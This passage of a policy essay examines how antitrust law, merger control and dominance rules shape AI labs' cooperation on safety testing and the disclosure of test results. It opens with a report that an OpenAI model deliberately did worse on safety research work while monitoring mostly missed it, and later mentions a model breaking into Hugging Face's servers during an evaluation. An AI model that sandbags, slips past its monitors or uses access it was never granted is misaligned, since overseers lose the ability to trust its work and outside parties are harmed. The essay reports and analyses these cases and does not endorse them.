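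OpenAI made a more serious admission in November 2026, when it reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. The model completed less of its coding work when OpenAI described the work as safety research than when OpenAI described similar work as improving AI capabilities. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behavior, and the company couldn't identify the exact cause.

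In this report, OpenAI told all of its customers that its model could underperform on purpose and that its monitors might not detect it, even though the company was in a tight race with Anthropic and Google. That seems to contradict the idea that close competitors always hide bad results. OpenAI may have wanted help with the problem or credit for candor, or it may have expected the story to come out anyway.

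The report may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. Few customers use the model for safety research, and a rival couldn't use the finding to build a more capable model. Anthropic redacted information that might have embarrassed it less but could have helped its competitors more. In these two cases, at least, the information's value to rivals is a better predictor of what the labs withheld than how bad it made them look.

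Two cases are limited evidence, and the sample is biased because outsiders see only the bad news that labs publish or that someone else uncovers. A lab that found a similar problem and didn't disclose it would look the same to them as a lab that never had one.

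## When antitrust law lets rival labs agree on safety and disclosure

Anthropic redacted evidence that could have helped its rivals, and it dropped its promise to stop partly because its rivals might not stop. Labs could avoid both problems by acting together. If they all published the same kind of test result, none would fall behind. But agreements between competitors draw scrutiny under US antitrust law, because companies that agree to test, publish or wait together may also be agreeing to compete less.

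Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't stop a lab from deciding on its own to publish its results, copy a rival's safety framework or hold back a model. It becomes relevant when a lab would do these things only if its rivals promised to do the same.

### Outright bans and the rule of reason

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, which means illegal whatever the reason for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually in this group. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

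A rule-of-reason case usually has three steps. Suppose three labs agree to use a single test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A customer who sues must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for instance because the labs stopped developing better tests. The labs can reply that the agreement lets customers compare their models. The customer can still win by showing that the labs could have made their models comparable without giving up their own tests.

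Victims who win an antitrust suit can normally recover three times their loss, so if an agreement cost customers $50 million, the labs would owe $150 million plus the customers' legal fees.

Safety alone is a weak antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competing on price would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so the society couldn't justify its rule by arguing that competition was harmful, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

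Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. They would have a stronger defense if they could show that their agreement made competition work better, for example by giving customers information they could trust.

The Supreme Court has also ruled on agreements about information in two cases involving dentists. In 1986 it ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists said insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for necessary treatment. The Court answered that competitors can't agree to withhold information from customers on the grounds that customers will make bad decisions with it.

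In 1999 the Court was more sympathetic to a California dental association that restricted advertising about discounts and quality. Because patients can't easily check such claims, the Court thought the restrictions might have prevented deception and wanted a closer look at their effects. By analogy, labs would have trouble defending a joint decision to withhold test results, but they might be able to agree not to advertise safety claims that nobody can check.

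### Which agreements carry the most risk

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes several ways labs could cooperate, from sharing information about incidents to pausing development together, and stresses that their legality depends on the details. The ranking below is rough and based on the cases above.

| What labs agree to do | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
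| Share incidents and threats | One lab warns the others about a new jailbreak | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Use common tests | Labs build one test for help with pathogens | Fairly low, if each lab can still run other tests |
| Follow a disclosure standard | Every system card reports how long outside testers had | Moderate; depends on whether labs may publish more |
| Limit disclosure | No lab publishes how often jailbreaks succeed | High, except for narrow limits on dangerous details |
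| Slow down | No lab trains a larger model for six months | Highest; a court might condemn it automatically |

A warning about a new jailbreak has little to do with prices or release dates, but labs that discuss one could move on to those subjects. Testing each other's unreleased models raises a similar problem, because each lab learns what its rival is about to sell. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

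A disclosure standard could help customers compare labs, and courts recognize that as a benefit to competition. The standard would be harder to defend if the leading labs wrote one that only they could afford to meet, then persuaded cloud companies not to serve other labs.

Joint limits on disclosure aren't always suspect either. Labs might reasonably agree not to publish test questions that would teach someone to grow a pathogen, but an agreement to hide the scores on those tests would be much closer to the dentists' agreement to withhold X-rays.

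Felstead calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most useful safety measure available. A lab whose model failed a safety test would notify the others, and all of them would stop developing that type of model until they had adequate protections. A court could easily see this as a limit on output.

OpenAI's charter makes a related promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building AI with human-level general abilities. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but Felstead points out that it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, which could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

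Less drastic agreements can also raise antitrust problems. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of a recent executive order that asks labs to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. A lab that offered 90 days would delay its release by another 60 days. Several labs might be willing to offer 90 days if the others agreed to do the same, but that agreement would delay products and might be illegal.

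### Car makers that held back cleaner technology

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. According to the complaint, the companies had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing or installing this equipment. They shared their patents, and each promised not to install a new device before the others did.

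The government accused the car makers of delaying pollution-control devices on at least three occasions. In 1964, for example, they allegedly agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, although 1966 was possible. That June, California approved exhaust devices made by four independent companies, which meant new cars would need them from 1966. The car makers soon found they could meet the earlier date with their own devices.

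The companies settled in 1969 without a trial, a fine or an admission of guilt. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls or restrict publicity about their research. They also had to license their existing pollution-control patents for free, and they couldn't answer regulators jointly about emission standards unless the regulators asked them to. That last condition matters for AI because regulators depend heavily on labs to say what is technically possible. If labs answer separately, a regulator can notice when one of them says it could meet a standard sooner.

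The European case concerned selective catalytic reduction, a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using more fluid removes more pollution but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had discussed tank sizes and refill distances at regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014. They had assured each other that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so.

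The European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies admitted taking part. The Commission reduced the fines because it had never before punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development.

The Commission accepted some of the engineers' joint work, telling the companies that they could standardize the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop dosing software. This cooperation made the technology easier to use, while the agreement on tanks limited how well it worked. Labs could likewise share a format for reporting incidents, but they shouldn't agree to do no more safety testing than the law requires.

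### When a disclosure standard becomes a ceiling

Competitors may want to agree to limit disclosure even when each would disclose more on its own. Suppose publishing one more test result costs a lab $2 million and wins it $5 million of profit from its only rival. A lab that publishes alone gains $3 million, and the silent lab loses $5 million. If both publish, neither takes business from the other and each loses $2 million. Each lab still publishes, because losing $2 million is better than losing $5 million. By agreeing to stay silent, they could save $4 million together, but the public would see neither result.

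A disclosure standard can become an agreement to limit disclosure if, for example, labs agree that their system cards will cover ten tests and each understands that the others won't publish an eleventh.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 car makers and their European trade association about €458 million in total, partly for a similar agreement about recycling. Besides jointly refusing to pay companies for scrapping old cars, the car makers had agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material it contained, even if those claims were true and useful. The Commission concluded that they wanted to keep customers from considering this information, which could have put pressure on the car makers to do better than the law required.

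A shared standard can also become a ceiling without any promise among labs not to exceed it. Customers may treat a lab that meets the standard as safe enough and ask nothing further. The lab then gains nothing by running more tests than the standard requires, much as OpenAI gains little legally by promising more than the minimum in its governance framework. Antitrust law can't do much about this, because each lab decides on its own whether to do more.

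In Levin, Peck and Ye's model, sellers disclose more when they form a cartel, but the cartel also controls prices, which no court would allow. Labs that coordinate disclosure but still compete on price would lack the cartel's main reason to disclose, which is that it can charge more after disclosing favorable information.

Labs are less likely to treat a standard as a maximum if it states that they may exceed it and lets them publish extra results without consulting the other members. Outside researchers and customers could also help write it and raise the minimum as tests improve.

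### The September 2026 lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

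The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make a subscription worth less. They don't object to labs asking the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

In a claim like this, the plaintiff has to show that there was an agreement. Public statements on the same day could be evidence of one, but four executives can also support the same policy without promising each other anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that companies' similar behavior isn't enough to sustain a lawsuit unless other facts suggest that they agreed on it. What each executive offered to do, and on what condition, would therefore matter a great deal.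 Offering to slow down if rivals do the same is much riskier legally than asking the government to make everyone slow down.

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between labs, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work to reassure the public.

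Defendants in class actions usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint, and a decision often takes months. Until then, even a lawsuit with weak evidence can discourage labs from talking to each other, because their lawyers must assume that a court might order the labs to hand over any message about a rival's plans.

### What the proposed exemption would allow

When Amodei asked for a waiver, Congress already had a bill before it containing an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced it on July 23, 2026. Banks's office presented the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), but the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes well beyond that.

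The bill lists six risks. They are theft or hostile use of AI by countries such as China, help with weapons, loss of control over critical infrastructure, loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system, AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of these outcomes likely, and unauthorized access to AI systems. It would protect two kinds of cooperation against these risks:

- Companies could share information and assistance in good faith.
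- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

Labs would have to show in court that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed risk. The bill defines "exclusive" to allow no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. That could be hard to prove because a six-month pause, for example, might save each lab a lot of money on computing, and a plaintiff would argue that the savings were part of the reason for the pause.

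The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the labs meant well. An agreement among American labs to pause might meet that standard if it let a less careful foreign lab take the lead.

The bill has a serious drawback for safety transparency. The government would have to withhold the labs' notices from the public, and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to argue for one. Labs could discover a danger, agree to delay their models because of it and tell the Justice Department, while customers and outside researchers learned nothing. Some details should stay secret, since a notice might describe an unfixed flaw, but the bill would keep the whole notice secret, with no release date or public summary.

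The bill also doesn't clearly protect an agreement to publish more. A common standard for system cards isn't an exchange of information between companies and doesn't delay or limit AI development, so labs that wanted one would probably still have to rely on the rule of reason. The bill does explicitly cover agreements to limit testing, which can itself be dangerous. Just Security mentions an OpenAI model that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

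Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar exemption in June as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) is narrower than the Senate bill in some ways. It would protect exchanges of information or assistance for coordinating a delay, whereas the Senate bill would protect the agreement itself. It would also deny protection if the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) determined that the companies weren't acting in good faith or were otherwise competing unfairly. This version would give labs less certainty but make it easier for the government to stop abuse. It would keep the notices as secret as the Senate bill would.

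Earlier in the year, senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Their effort began well before the September debate about slowing down.

### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters say legal uncertainty stops cooperation that would probably be legal. Researchers who find a flaw may need to warn another lab within hours, but company lawyers need much longer to work out whether the warning is allowed. The Just Security article, whose authors helped develop the bill, cites testimony from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole said the Forum's members had discussed how to identify distillation, in which someone trains a model on a rival model's answers, but had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

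The supporters' main precedent is cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Some companies remained nervous, so Congress passed an explicit exemption in December 2015. The supporters concede that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but say it made the law far clearer. Congress has not made it permanent, and the latest extension ran only to September 30, 2026, according to Legis1.

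The precedent is strongest for sharing information about threats. A company that warns a rival about a hacker still has an incentive to compete with it. Agreeing to delay a product reduces competition, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 didn't protect agreements like that.

Most of the evidence that antitrust law keeps labs from cooperating comes from companies and lawyers who want the law changed. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption, and labs already exchange some information through the Forum. An exemption might therefore make less difference than its supporters hope, especially to what labs publish.

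Opponents mainly worry that the largest labs would use an exemption to protect their lead. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the Trump administration called the labs' request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse."

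Ferguson's argument is more convincing about a slowdown than about sharing test results. If the leaders stop for six months, they keep their customers and spend less on the race. A newcomer outside the agreement gains six months to catch up, but it loses that chance if regulation makes the pause compulsory. But a shared test might help a newcomer prove that its model is as safe as the leaders', if it can afford to run the test.

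### Routes short of an exemption

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing law gives labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. The available routes differ in how much protection they give labs and how much information they give the public.

| Route | Protection for labs | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
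| Justice Department business review letter | The department states whether it currently intends to sue | The request and the reply |
| Registered research joint venture | Rule of reason; single instead of triple damages | Who the members are and their general aims |
| Standard-setting body | Rule of reason, with extra protection for the body but not its members | Usually the standard itself |
| Government-led talks | Protection for lobbying; otherwise depends on the law behind the talks | Depends on the government |
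| Banks and Schiff bill | A defense against antitrust claims, if labs can prove it applies | Nothing from the notices |

A business review letter suits a detailed plan, such as a common disclosure standard. The labs describe the plan, and the Justice Department says whether it expects to challenge it. The letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing. Just Security also objects that such reviews often take months, which is a serious problem for an urgent threat but not for a standard that labs might use for years. The government can also speed up reviews, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days.

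A research joint venture can register under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If a registered project violated antitrust law and cost customers $50 million, its members would owe $50 million in damages instead of the usual triple amount, $150 million. Labs could use this route to build shared tests or pay for experiments too expensive for one lab. Felstead notes that the act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, and proposes a narrow, temporary exception for pauses linked to a specific danger. According to Just Security, the registration process is too formal for researchers who need to talk informally at short notice.

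Standard-setting bodies can bring in customers, academics and smaller labs, but large companies can also gain control of them. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to attend a meeting of a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by 394 to 390. They claimed plastic was a fire hazard, but they also stood to lose sales to it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their conduct. An AI standard written by the leading labs could exclude rivals in the same way, for instance by requiring a test that works only on the leaders' kind of model.

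In government-led talks, officials can decide what labs discuss and keep them away from prices. Antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby the government together, so labs can jointly ask for a disclosure law. But an official's approval doesn't automatically make a private agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that their price fixing was legal because federal officials had known about it and tolerated or encouraged it. A law requiring every lab to publish the same information would avoid this problem, since the labs wouldn't have to agree on anything.

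General guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC could make all of these routes easier to use. In 2000, they published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm, but they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. They could state in new guidelines, for example, that labs may agree on a minimum level of disclosure if each remains free to publish more.

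Guidance was also the most popular choice in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts chosen by the business group. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as the steel conduit makers did. Another thought the 1978 engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. That expert preferred guidance partly because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

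The panel wasn't unanimous. One expert wanted "an exemption or guidance" for any explicit coordination. Another thought the government should regulate frontier AI directly, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent harm. The Chamber didn't name the respondents or report how many there were, so the survey is better evidence of the main arguments than of how widely antitrust lawyers accept them.

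### European law

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can exempt an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A separate rule automatically exempts many joint research projects, but only if competitors have a combined market share of 25 percent or less. In Menlo's latest figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 86 percent of spending by US companies, and they would probably exceed the 25 percent limit in Europe too.

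The European Commission's 2023 guidelines give outsiders more weight than the American cases do, but not full weight. Companies can count some benefits to society, such as cleaner air, if the customers who bear the cost of an agreement share enough of the benefit. Suppose a joint safety standard costs AI customers €10 million and prevents €100 million of expected harm, spread evenly over the population. If the customers are a tenth of the population, their share of the benefit is €10 million and the agreement just breaks even for them. If they are a twentieth, their share is €5 million and the agreement falls short, even though its total benefit is ten times its cost.

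The same guidelines describe when competitors can safely agree on sustainability standards. Among other conditions, the process must be open to all interested competitors, and companies must remain free to set themselves higher standards. It isn't clear that the Commission would treat AI safety as a sustainability goal, but a disclosure standard would need the second condition to avoid becoming a ceiling on what labs disclose.

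## What merger control and dominance rules can do for safety transparency

Competition authorities can affect what labs disclose even when the labs have no agreement with each other. They can influence the number of labs by blocking mergers or breaking companies up, or they can set rules for how a powerful lab behaves. Theory and evidence from other industries are mixed on whether having more labs would increase disclosure, so authorities have little reason to aim for a particular number. Rules on conduct look more promising, but competition law mainly protects customers, while the worst AI risks fall largely on other people.

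### Lost quality as harm from a merger

US law prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and the EU and UK have similar rules. Authorities usually worry about higher prices, but they also count lower quality and slower innovation as harm. Suppose two labs each charge $100 a month for a model that comes with a detailed report on its safety tests. After merging, they still charge $100 but no longer provide the report. If customers would pay only $95 for the model without the report, dropping it is equivalent to raising the price by about 5 percent.

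The European Commission has considered effects on privacy and innovation when reviewing mergers. When it reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn in 2016, it treated privacy as something on which professional networks compete. In 2017 it approved the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont only after DuPont agreed to sell much of its pesticide business, including its global research organization, because it expected the merged company would otherwise develop fewer new pesticides. An authority could similarly argue that two AI labs compete on safety testing and would do less of it after a merger.

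This argument covers only information that customers value, so losing a report on whether an AI model could help terrorists might count for little. The authority would also have to show that the labs had published more because they were rivals. In Levin, Peck and Ye's economic model, a single owner discloses more than two competitors do but charges much higher prices, so blocking the merger would help customers but reduce disclosure.

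### Two labs that want to merge

Imagine a market of four labs with shares of 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent, which gives an HHI of 2,750. If the two smallest merge, the new HHI is

35² + 30² + 35² = 1,225 + 900 + 1,225 = 3,350

The increase of 600 is twice the product of the merging labs' shares (2 × 20 × 15). The US agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. This merger far exceeds both limits.

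The labs could reply that they would test more thoroughly if they merged. Suppose each spends $100 million a year on safety tests, including $60 million on tests the other lab also runs. The merged lab could run every test for $140 million and spend the remaining $60 million on new ones. But the agencies would ask why the merged lab wouldn't keep the money, and whether the labs could save as much by building shared tests without merging.

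The HHI test can also miss deals that matter for safety. A lab with Anthropic's 55 percent share in Menlo's latest figures could buy a rival with 0.9 percent and raise the HHI by only 99 points, even if that rival's researchers most often exposed the lab's mistakes. Buying an outside tester wouldn't raise the HHI at all, because testers don't sell models. *Nächster Coup von OpenAI?* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was considering buying Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity specialist. A purchase like this might improve a lab's defenses, but any rivals that used the same specialist would have to find another or trust one owned by a competitor. Authorities can challenge such deals, but they need evidence beyond market shares.

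Other deals may never reach a regulator. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue of $150 million. EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU, and Hugging Face is too small to meet that threshold. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of an earlier deal that was also below the threshold, its purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai, and a court is due to rule in December 2026.

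### The German Facebook case

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining data from users' accounts with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless users freely agreed. Facebook was free to use, so the authority objected to its terms rather than its price. It used EU data protection law to judge those terms and argued that Facebook had abused its dominance by making people accept worse ones. Germany's Federal Court of Justice provisionally backed the order in 2020, emphasizing that users couldn't choose a less intrusive version.

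In July 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may consider whether a company has broken data protection law when deciding whether the company has abused its dominance. The authority must consult the data protection regulators and can't contradict their decisions. The ruling came from a German case against Meta, Facebook's owner, which dropped its appeal in October 2024 after giving users more control over their data.

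An authority could try the same argument against a dominant lab that says little about its models' risks. It would argue that the lab's customers pay the usual price but learn less about those risks than they would in a competitive market. The authority would first have to prove dominance, which EU courts generally presume at a market share of 50 percent and German law at 40 percent. Menlo's figure of 55 percent for Anthropic covers only US companies, and Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI so recently that its share is weak evidence of lasting power.

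The authority would also need a legal standard to judge the disclosure by. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to tell businesses that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. A dominant lab that withheld this information would be the best test case. A case about catastrophic risks would be harder to build, because labs report those mainly to the EU's AI Office rather than to customers.

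The hardest part of a dominance case would be linking poor disclosure to market power. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI are far from dominant, but they got worse grades for sharing information than Anthropic and OpenAI in the 2026 AI Safety Index. A market leader could cite them as evidence that customers wouldn't learn more from a lab without market power. The Facebook case also took more than eight years from the start of the investigation, and a frontier lab might release dozens of models in that time.

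American law offers even less scope for this argument. A monopolist doesn't violate US antitrust law just by giving customers a bad deal, but the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The FTC might obtain evidence that labs have kept out of public reports, but it normally keeps such evidence confidential.

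### Cloud companies with stakes in labs

A company can gain influence over a lab without taking it over. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI and the investments in Anthropic by Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion). All three investors also develop their own AI models.

To varying degrees, the agreements gave the investors a share of revenue, a right to be consulted, and access to the labs' technology and financial data. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that the investors might use what they learned to build competing products, but didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Troutman, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), was unsure how much the staff report would matter under the Trump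 administration.

UK merger law recognizes three levels of control, which the law firm Macfarlanes lists from lowest to highest as material influence, control in practice and legal control. A company that moves up a level may trigger a review. In March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved up to control in practice, so the partnership didn't qualify for review. A CMA official cautioned that this was not a clean bill of health, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. In 2024 the CMA had decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic didn't qualify either, and the European Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

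Measured concentration depends heavily on whether an investor and a lab are counted as one company. In an early 2024 version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) gave ChatGPT 39 percent of the 2023 market and Microsoft's products, which also ran on OpenAI's models, 30 percent. The two add 2,421 points to the HHI if counted separately and 4,761 if counted as one company with 69 percent.

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In July 2026 it agreed to fund the French lab Mistral's computing expansion without taking new shares (Stanciuc 2026, *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*). Microsoft's annual filing also shows $24.1 billion of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior 2026). Microsoft therefore profits from OpenAI's growth as a supplier as well as an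 owner.

Part-ownership of a rival could weaken a lab's incentive to win customers from it by disclosing good results, though a small passive stake probably has little effect. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, with no voting rights or board seats. Suppose Google DeepMind spends $2 million to publish a test result that wins it $5 million of profit from Anthropic. Google's share of Anthropic's loss is $0.7 million, which reduces Google's net gain from $3 million to $2.3 million, so publishing is still profitable.

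An investor with influence over one lab and a large stake in another could have a bigger effect. Suppose it owns 25 percent of lab A and 20 percent of lab B. If A publishes the same result at B's expense, the investor gains $0.75 million through A and loses $1 million through B, so it would prefer that A not publish. But if A could publish a safety technique at a cost of $1 million and save B $3 million, the investor would lose $0.25 million through A and gain $0.6 million through B, so it would favor a disclosure that A would otherwise avoid. Shared ownership might therefore discourage labs from advertising that they are safer than their rivals, but encourage them to help their rivals become safer.

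### A regulated utility or an open market

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. Suppose each lab spends $10 billion a year on training, and customers pay the labs a total of $25 billion a year beyond the cost of running the models. The market can support two labs but not three. If training costs triple and those payments only double, it can support just one.

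Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few labs to lead and thought governments might need to regulate them like public utilities, with audits, minimum standards and perhaps licenses. Under disclosure rules they compared to those for banks, a lab might have to publish basic facts about its model, its results on specified tests and its safety precautions, and give researchers easier access than commercial users get. They also suggested requiring labs to invest in safety research in proportion to their risks, much as banks must hold capital. If the requirement were 5 percent of revenue, Anthropic would have to spend $850 million a quarter at its third-quarter rate. Officials would have to decide what counted as safety research.

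By November 2024 several labs had caught up with OpenAI, and Korinek and Vipra treated concentration more as a future danger than a present one. They were unsure whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. They also described a feedback loop in which the lab with the best AI uses it to develop the next model sooner and pulls further ahead. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research makes this feedback loop a more immediate concern.

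A regulated monopoly could make disclosure easier. The regulator could let the lab charge enough to pay for tests that mainly benefit outsiders, and the lab would have no close rivals to learn from its reports. But the regulator could not check the lab's claims against those of another lab. Vipra and Korinek also warn that private monopolies have often gained influence over their regulators and let quality slip.

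Supporters of open competition want authorities to prevent this dependence on one company. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favor its own AI products through pricing or access to computing power. The EU's antitrust chief has also argued that competition reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Vipra and Korinek warn that if much of the economy relied on one model, a single flaw could cause widespread failures.

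Some ways of keeping the market open could be dangerous. To weaken the feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra consider requiring labs to share research results and details of their models' design. This kind of transparency would help rivals build powerful models without informing the public about the risks. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that governments may have to sacrifice some competition if AI becomes dangerous enough.

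Breaking up the leading lab would be more drastic. Splitting Anthropic's 55 percent share in Menlo's latest figures into two equal parts would lower the HHI from at least 4,067 to about 2,555, which is still highly concentrated. If each new company kept a copy of the same model, the public would also depend on two sets of safeguards instead of one. Vipra and Korinek consider break-ups only as a last resort and would divide companies by function, for instance by separating frontier labs from cloud computing. This might make labs more independent without adding a competitor.

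### Changing conduct without changing the number of labs

Authorities and lawmakers have several ways to increase disclosure while leaving the market's structure alone.

| Tool | When it is available | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger condition | When labs want to merge | Reports that the merged lab might otherwise drop | Must address harm from the merger |
| UK conduct requirement | After the CMA designates a company | Information that users need | May not cover harm to outsiders |
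| FTC study | At any time | Answers to the same questions from every lab | The FTC can't publish trade secrets |
| Access for evaluators | Usually after a new law | Bad results that labs would keep private | Leaks and security risks |
| Reporting duty tied to size | After a new law | Regular reports from large labs | Can miss small labs with dangerous models |

Merger conditions can be detailed and last for years. When the European Commission approved Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit in 2020, Google promised to keep users' health data out of its advertising business for at least ten years, and an independent trustee monitors compliance. Two merging labs could promise to keep publishing every type of safety report that either had published before the merger.

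The Hugging Face deal could be a more immediate test. The platform hosts AI models and documentation of their uses and risks. Nvidia has pledged to keep it open and compatible with other companies' chips, and Bologa reports that European regulators are examining the pledge. If they have the power to review the deal, they could try to make the pledge binding and extend it to researchers' access to models and documentation. They would need to show that the deal threatened that access.

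In Britain, the CMA can act without a merger by designating a company with lasting market power as having "strategic market status" and then imposing rules on it, including rules to give users the information they need to make good decisions. It proposed this status for Microsoft's business software in October 2026, according to The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns* (2026). EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that a decision is due in 2027 and that the CMA has listed AI features among possible subjects for further work. The CMA could in principle require clearer information about those features' risks, but the rules exist to protect users rather than everyone a model might harm.

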